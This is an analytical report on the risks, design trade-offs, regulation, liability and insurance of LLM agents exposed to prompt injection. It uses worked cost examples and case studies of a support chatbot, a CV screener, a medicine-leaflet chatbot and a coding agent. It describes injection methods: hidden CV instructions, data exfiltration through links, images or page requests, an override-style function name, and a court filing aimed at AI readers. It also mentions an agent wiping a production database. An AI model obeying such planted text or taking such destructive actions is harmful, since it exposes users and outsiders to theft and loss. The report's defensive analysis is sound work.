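The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that agents can usefully automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, but say organisations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also recommend starting with little access and expanding it in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it.

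This makes the most sense when nobody knows *N* or *p*. A company that starts with the limited assistant can count how many injections arrive and how many work, while the harm in the example is only £8,000 a year. If it starts with the broad version, it learns the same thing, but each successful injection does £250,000 of harm. The agencies also write for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, whose worst case may be a power cut rather than a lost contract.

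Taken literally, the advice would rule out many useful tools. Almost any inbox contains something sensitive, so the advice would exclude even an agent that only summarised mail, although the agent's expected harm is tiny compared with its benefit. The advice may not cover such a summariser at all, since the agencies define agents as systems that act, and a summariser without tools barely does. Their advice on human approval for high-impact actions also suggests that they expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised the guidance as advice to use agents only where strictly necessary. A more practical reading is that the burden of proof should grow with the harm an agent could do.

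### Narrow designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would allow more than the agencies do, as long as the developer builds the agent for one application and follows their design patterns. These patterns lower *H̄* and *H*(*P*) in the two rules but also reduce *B*.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some support for making that trade. It compares 78 papers on attacks and defences and tests eight defences, from text filters to programs that monitor what an agent does. None of the eight combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency (a short wait for the result). A developer therefore has to give up one of the three, and the developer of a narrow tool knows which one its users need least.

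Besides summaries and automatic replies, the invented company could choose a third version that drafts replies and leaves the staff to send them. Suppose it saves £700,000 a year and each successful attack costs £20,000, because employees catch most of the false drafts. At a *p* of 0.2%, its net value is £620,000, better than either of the other versions. At 0.02%, it is worth £692,000, only £8,000 less than the broad version, so the company would give up very little to avoid a large loss if *p* turned out to be high.

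However, a narrow tool is no use to someone whose work keeps changing. If a company needs thirty narrow tools, it has to write and maintain thirty sets of rules, and its staff may instead paste confidential mail into the general chatbots they use at home. The comparison should include the harm from that too.

### Broad agents that keep improving

OpenAI calls agent mode in its Atlas browser one of its most general-purpose agent features, and accepts that it "expands the security threat surface". The company wants users to trust the agent as they would a highly competent colleague who knows about security. The benefit could be very large, because one agent can do thousands of tasks that nobody would build a separate tool for. Continuous hardening can also lower *p* for every user at once. In the invented example, cutting *p* from 0.2% to 0.02% is worth £900,000 a year to users of the broad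 version and only £7,200 to users of the limited one, so the developer of a broad agent has good reason to spend heavily on hardening.

Even so, hardening affects only *p*, so it doesn't help a company that couldn't survive the worst case. More training may not always lower *p*. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of injection with scams misleading.

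By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from successful attacks. It said the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through lies, and that filters usually miss them because spotting a lie often takes context a filter doesn't have. Its Safe Url safeguard checks whether the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way.

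That brings OpenAI closer to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues than its Atlas post suggested. They still disagree about whether a developer can add enough limits to a general agent after building it. For a user who follows OpenAI's advice, the two approaches are nearly the same, because a general agent with one specific task and no access to the user's accounts is a limited application for that session. OpenAI recommends staying logged out when possible and giving the agent specific tasks, and it warns against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

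### Four applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the threats to ten applications and several possible designs for each. The table covers four of these applications. The maximum harm listed for each is what a carelessly built version with more access than it needs could cause. The harm estimates and verdicts come from applying this report's definitions to the paper's cases.

| Application | Maximum harm | Minimum harm | Best design | Verdict |
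|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | An attacker reads or changes any customer's orders | One customer loses an order, or the company is embarrassed | Action-selector and context minimisation, with access to one customer's data | Deploy |
| CV screener | One applicant decides the whole shortlist | One applicant takes another's place | Map-reduce | Deploy for sorting, with a person reading the shortlisted CVs |
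| Medicine-leaflet chatbot | A patient follows invented advice and dies | A patient misses a warning | Context minimisation, showing only the leaflet's own words | Deploy only if the main warnings always appear |
| Software-engineering agent | Hostile code reaches everyone who installs the software | A hidden flaw gets through review and reaches users | Dual LLM with strict formats, in a sandbox | Deploy for reviewed code, without publishing credentials |

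#### Customer-service chatbot

A furniture shop's chatbot answers questions about products and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. It looks up answers in the company's own documents, so outsiders have little chance to plant an injection as long as those documents don't include product reviews. Most attacks would come through the customer's message. A customer might try to return someone else's order, which the shop can prevent by giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's account. An attacker might also trick a customer into pasting in a prompt that makes the chatbot send out the customer's data through a link or image.

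A customer can get around a filter that rejects off-topic questions if it makes one decision about the whole message, for example by combining a question about sofas with a request for a joke about the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a stricter version that compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the closest match. An attacker might still make the filter choose the wrong request, but every request on the list should be safe to run. The shop would be unable to handle some unusual but legitimate questions.

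The chatbot meets both rules if the shop also caps refunds, as it would for a human employee. But its benefit may be modest because customers can already do all of these things on the website. A shop with a good website and few customer calls might not need the chatbot.

#### CV screener

Suppose an employer wants to use a language model to rank applicants and answer questions about them. If one model reads all the CVs together, an applicant can hide an instruction in their CV to rank them first or to ignore anyone who has worked for a certain company. If 200 people apply for ten interviews, one hostile CV could determine who gets all ten. If a separate model scores each CV and ordinary software ranks the scores, that CV can take only one of the interview places.

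Summaries are harder to protect. Even if ordinary search software, rather than a model, picks the best matches, a model that then summarises them will read whatever they contain. An attacker can tailor a CV to the public job advertisement so that it is selected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a privileged model write a template, such as a sentence comparing two candidates' years of experience, with separate models supplying the numbers. A hostile CV can still supply a false number, but an applicant could also do this by lying, without any prompt injection.

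*N* could be high here, because adding hidden text takes an applicant almost no effort and a job is worth a lot. *H̄* looks low to the employer, who may hire someone nearly as good and never notice. The rejected applicant bears most of the harm, so the employer shouldn't let the score automatically reject anyone near the cut-off, and a person should read the shortlisted CVs as plain text, where hidden instructions become visible. If the model only extracts a few facts, such as degrees and years of experience, an online form could collect them with no injection risk.

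#### Medicine-leaflet chatbot

This chatbot answers questions about a medicine from the leaflet in its box. Regulators control the leaflets closely, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that they contain no injections. An attack must then come through the user's question, and a user who makes the chatbot give dangerous advice will usually know that the advice is false. The manufacturer still has a legal problem. In some jurisdictions the chatbot is not allowed to discuss competitors or say anything that isn't in the leaflet, and even telling someone with a headache to ask a doctor could count as medical advice.

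The best design uses the model only to find the relevant passages, which software then displays word for word. An injection can't add a false dose to the answer, but it could cause the answer to omit a contraindication (a reason someone shouldn't take the medicine). Ordinary software can lower this risk by showing the leaflet's main warnings with every answer. A friendlier version, in which a model summarises the passages without seeing the question, could leave out a warning even with no attacker.

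The alternatives to the chatbot are a search box and a paper leaflet that many people never read. The chatbot probably prevents more harm than it causes if it gets more patients to see the warnings, but it may not if patients treat a short answer as complete and throw the leaflet away.

#### Software-engineering agent

A coding agent reads online documentation, installs packages, writes code and adds it to the company's shared project. A single hostile page of documentation could make it add a security flaw, install a malicious package or leak secrets. The attack on Cline showed how far such damage can spread when an agent's machine has a route to the credentials for publishing software. Agents can also do great damage without an attacker. According to ITPro, one wiped the production database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. An attacker with the same access could do that on purpose,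 too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Removing access to the publishing credentials and the production database greatly lowers the maximum harm, but the minimum harm stays high because the task is to write code that other people will run.

In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the agent never reads outside documentation. Instead, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strict list of functions and their inputs, in which names might be limited to 30 characters. The name "ignore_previous_instructions" would fit, but it leaves little room to say what to do instead. The agent also loses the documentation's explanations and worked examples, which programmers rely on heavily. A sandbox that allows only trusted sources lets the agent read their explanations but blocks much of the web.

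The benefit is probably the largest of the four, so a company can afford to spend a lot on safeguards. A sandboxed agent with trusted documentation should pass both rules when it writes an internal tool that colleagues review and can easily roll back. In software for a pacemaker or a power station, a hidden flaw could cause a loss too large to bear. In those cases, the company should keep untrusted text away from the agent entirely or have people write the code.

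## Who may accept the remaining risk

An employer can benefit overall from a CV screener even though most of the harm from a hidden instruction falls on an applicant who never chose the tool. That benefit doesn't settle whether the employer was entitled to take the risk. The same problem arises wherever a tool handles other people's data or money.

### Four parties

In the case of Alice's email assistant, the parties are the model's developer, the employer who deploys the assistant, Alice, and outsiders whose data or money the assistant can access.

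| Party | What it knows | What it gains | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, including unpublished attacks | Fees and market share | Reputation, customers, possibly lawsuits |
| Employer | What the assistant can reach, and what its contracts are worth | Staff time | Money, secrets, customers' trust |
| Alice | What is in her mailbox and which messages matter | Less time spent on email | Private data, savings, perhaps her job |
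| Outsiders | Usually not even that the assistant exists | Perhaps a faster reply | Private letters, money sent to a false account |

The developer is best placed to estimate how often injections succeed, and the employer is best placed to estimate how much harm one would do. Each needs the other's estimate to calculate the risk. If Alice uses ChatGPT on a personal account, there is no employer or other intermediary, and OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer.

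A reasonable test is that people can accept a risk if they roughly understand it, could refuse it, and would bear the harm themselves. Alice may be unable to refuse it if her employer installs the assistant for all staff. The outsiders would bear the harm, but they can't refuse a risk they have never heard of.

### The people who wrote the emails

Suppose Alice reads a clear warning and accepts that a stranger might steal her archive. It contains her payslips, a price list that a supplier sent in confidence, and a letter from her sister about a diagnosis. Alice can accept the risk to her payslips, but she can't accept the risk on behalf of her sister, who may have written the letter years before the assistant existed. An attacker could also send false invoices from Alice's address to people who have nothing in her archive.

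Requiring consent from everyone who writes to Alice seems too strict, because it would make email unworkable. Her correspondents already take the chance that she will forward a message, lose her phone or fall for a scam, and nobody asks a thousand people for permission before changing mail programs. But they have accepted only the sort of risk they would expect from an ordinary mailbox. A summariser that can't send anything adds very little to that risk. If an assistant can search 20,000 messages and send mail, however, one malicious email could expose them all. The correspondents can't limit this extra risk, so the employer has to do it for them.

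Some laws do require everyone's consent. PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes Section 631(a), a Californian wiretapping provision that makes a third party liable if it learns the contents of a communication without the consent of all parties. In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs said that Google's call-centre software let Google analyse and use their calls without proper consent. The court found it plausible that Google could use the data for its own purposes, because Google's contract reserved rights to do so. The case did not involve prompt injection, but it shows that a business's agreement to use an AI tool doesn't necessarily cover the people who talk to that business.

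### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI lets users choose whether to take more or less of this risk. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for companies, schools and healthcare organisations. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small business accounts that customers set up themselves.

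The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes when a user turns it on:

- ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be old or missing.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research and agent mode stop working.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, can't connect to the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, although it can still read files the user uploads.
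- On personal and small business accounts, ChatGPT blocks live access to outside services, and app actions that write data, where these conflict with the mode's protections. Its personal finance and shopping-agent features are also unavailable.

A request for a live web page can carry stolen data to the site's owner, as in Dongol's example with the account number. Lockdown Mode blocks this kind of theft by limiting ChatGPT to OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. Ayush Paul's site with a link for each letter of the alphabet would fail too, because Paul would never see which links the model followed.

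None of this depends on recognising an injection. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the mode because its restrictions appear to be deterministic and don't rely on another AI system that an attacker could fool.

An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change the answer, so a trick like Barracuda's invoice could still work. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user can turn the mode off for a single chat, so an instruction saved to memory during a locked chat could take effect in an unlocked one.

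Alice's employer would have more to do than a private user, because in company-managed workspaces the mode doesn't automatically disable every app, and an administrator chooses which ones remain. OpenAI advises against enabling any app the company doesn't trust, and against write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though an attacker could then steal the data by another route. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all theft, because data may still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

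### Elevated Risk labels

In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a warning label for certain features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label marks features with risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. It usually comes with an explanation of the risk.

OpenAI wrote in February that the labels would cover "a short list of existing capabilities". Neither the announcement nor the help page gives the list, and their only example is network access for Codex. A developer who turns on this access sees the label beside settings that restrict which sites Codex may contact and what kinds of request it may make. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use.

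The help page also excludes labelled features from the standard representations and warranties that OpenAI makes for its generally available services. A user who turns one on therefore gets a warning and gives up some contractual protection. This can shift risk between OpenAI and Alice, but her sister hasn't agreed to any terms.

### What the default should be

Willison infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's announcement says most users don't need the mode and gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of those who do. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, who describes the group somewhat more broadly, as people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

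These positions are compatible because Willison is describing what happens when a capable attacker tries, while OpenAI is describing the typical user, whom such an attacker may never target. But OpenAI's claim depends on how many attacks ordinary users face, and the announcement gives no figures. OpenAI has also changed its wording. In June, The Decoder quoted an OpenAI FAQ as saying that injection "is not currently a major risk", though its impact could grow. On the current help page, OpenAI answers the same question by calling injection "a known security risk", without saying how large the risk is.

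OpenAI has good reason to leave the mode off by default. The mode removes agent mode, deep research and live browsing, which are among the main reasons to use ChatGPT instead of a search engine. If OpenAI turned it on for everyone, many people would probably turn it off without reading the explanation.

But leaving the choice to users gives too little weight to harm to other people. Let *b* be the yearly value of a feature to the user, *e*ᵤ the expected harm to the user and *e*ₒ the expected harm to outsiders. A self-interested user keeps the feature on if

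$$b > e_u$$

while everyone together is better off only if

$$b > e_u + e_o$$

Suppose that letting an assistant browse the web while connected to her mailbox is worth £30 a year to Alice, but exposes her to £10 of expected harm and her correspondents to £40. She keeps browsing on because she gains £20, although she and her correspondents together lose £20. A clearer warning wouldn't change her decision, because she has already weighed the benefit and risk to herself correctly.

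Recommending the mode mainly to prominent people can also leave their data exposed through other people's accounts. A chief executive's emails are also in every recipient's inbox, and an attacker can target whichever recipient has the loosest settings. Stuckey's criterion, the kind of data someone handles, addresses this better than the announcement's examples do.

As a compromise, the default could depend on the session. ChatGPT could block the channels that can send data out when a user connects a mailbox or opens private files, and leave them open in other chats. This would apply Meta's Rule of Two by default. Someone who only wants tomorrow's weather would be unaffected, but people who need private files and the live web together would have to opt in and would lose some convenience.

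### Does the scam comparison blame users?

The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams, arguing that it shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for tricks because people do. Training can help people resist scams, which exploit inattention and trust, but injection exploits the way language models work, so The Decoder considers it OpenAI's job to find a technical fix.

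The best reply is that a duty to find a fix doesn't protect anyone while no fix exists. Alice can protect her accounts today by staying logged out when a task doesn't need them, and only she knows which tasks those are. The comparison also doesn't imply that victims should pay. Nobody expects card fraud to disappear, yet banks in many countries refund most unauthorised card payments. OpenAI could likewise compensate people harmed by injection while saying that it will never be fully solved.

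This reply works for advice about access but not for advice about spotting attacks. OpenAI also tells users to check confirmation requests carefully, but Alice can't see an instruction written in invisible characters, however careful she is. It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for how often injections succeed, and whoever grants the privileges responsible for how much harm a successful injection can do. With ChatGPT, OpenAI and the user share the second responsibility, because OpenAI decides which privileges to offer and sets the defaults.

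The Decoder's complaint is strongest on compensation, since OpenAI excludes labelled features from its usual warranties. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) similarly asks why anyone would trust Visa's AI shopping agent if Visa won't take responsibility for purchases the agent makes against a customer's wishes. A company that had to refund such purchases would also have a direct financial reason to prevent them.

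### Official duties

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, whose joint guidance of May 2026 favours low-risk tasks, also warn that agents make it hard to establish who caused a loss. In their example, several agents each make part of the decision to approve a payment, and the result is wrong. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice was at fault. They recommend detailed logging by default, a single audit log across all agents, and answers that give sources for their key points. They also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

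For deployers, the guidance adds that policies should "define legal accountability and risk ownership". It does not specify who should own the risk, and an organisation can ignore it because it is advice.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) goes further. ETSI, a European standards body, first published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and in December turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Like most standards, it binds a company only if a law or contract says so. In it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Several requirements bear on prompt injection:

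- Before deciding to create a system, the developer or operator must document the need for it along with its security risks.
- They must grant the system only the permissions it needs to function, and assess the risk of each.
- Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must pass this on to users.
- Anyone who relies on human oversight to control a risk must build and verify technical measures that support it.

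The third requirement applies directly to prompt injection. A company that sells an assistant like Alice's would have to tell her employer that the problem has no complete fix, and her employer would have to tell Alice. Nobody would have to tell the people who write to her.

ETSI has a category for outsiders, "affected entities", but says only that developers and operators "should" support them during and after an incident. It recommends setting out the process in contracts with users, which Alice's sister would never see. Perhaps through a drafting mistake, the definition covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, it leaves out an applicant rejected by a hijacked CV screener.

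Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err. This description fits prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. The article requires security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum attack success rate, so a developer can't tell from the text alone whether 1% would be acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

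These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards developers need in order to comply were late. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety laws. Stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the CV screener would have to comply from December 2027. An ordinary email assistant would probably never have to comply, although the worst harm it could cause may be greater.

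### Court decisions

No court appears to have settled who must pay when a prompt injection causes a tool to harm someone. The 2025 and 2026 cases that involve prompt injection mostly concern the person accused of writing the injection.

In July 2026, a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut hid text in a court filing that instructed any AI system reading it to rule in his favour. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and banned him from filing electronically. Paganini (2026) reports in *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* that this may be the first known sanction of its kind. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, a federal case in Massachusetts, one company accuses another of using prompt injection to steal trade secrets. The law firm Kilpatrick writes in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that it is unsettled whether extracting a system's hidden instructions this way is theft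 or lawful reverse engineering, though it thinks existing legal authority favours calling it theft.

Regulators seem to have responded mainly with guidance and warnings so far. The Decoder noted that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has issued a warning about prompt injection attacks.

A German ruling about ordinary AI mistakes may matter more for deployers. On 12 June 2026, the court held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI-written search summaries and temporarily ordered it to stop spreading them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google's disclaimer telling users to check the information was not enough to protect the company. Google said it would appeal. If other courts follow this reasoning, a warning label may not protect the operator of a tool compromised by prompt injection from third-party claims either. But that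 operator could at least blame an attacker, which Google could not do because nobody had attacked its summaries.

### Insurance

An insurer can take on part of the risk for a fee. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on insurers' public statements. None of the 26 expressly covered or excluded Willison's lethal trifecta. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the trifecta's three elements before relying on insurance. They also want insurers to examine an agent's configuration before offering cover.

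In January 2026, a US organisation that writes standard policy forms introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability insurance. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. If a patient were harmed because a prompt injection made a medicine-leaflet chatbot omit a warning, a manufacturer with this exclusion might have to pay the claim itself. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a wider exclusion for other kinds of liability, which Leung and colleagues judged to apply to 39 of the 55 threats. AIUC, a specialist AI insurer, publicly claims to cover 44.

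The law firm Fenwick regards cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for now, but it may not clearly cover an injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies assume an unauthorised intruder, and may not pay when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials. An injection does involve an attacker, but Alice's assistant acts through her account, so its actions look much like authorised use to the insurer. Leung and colleagues give "unauthorized access" as an example of contested wording, since insurers and customers could disagree about whether it includes an injection.

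An insurance policy may also pay less for an AI claim than its overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a policy with a $5 million limit that pays only $500,000 for such a claim. With that policy, a company that could bear a $1 million loss by itself should set its largest bearable loss at $1.5 million, not $6 million, and only if it is confident that the policy would pay at all.

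Insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, but a failure at one model provider could affect thousands of customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many policyholders. An injection that worked on every copy of a popular model could cause similar losses, so insurance may be hardest to find for the most damaging attacks.
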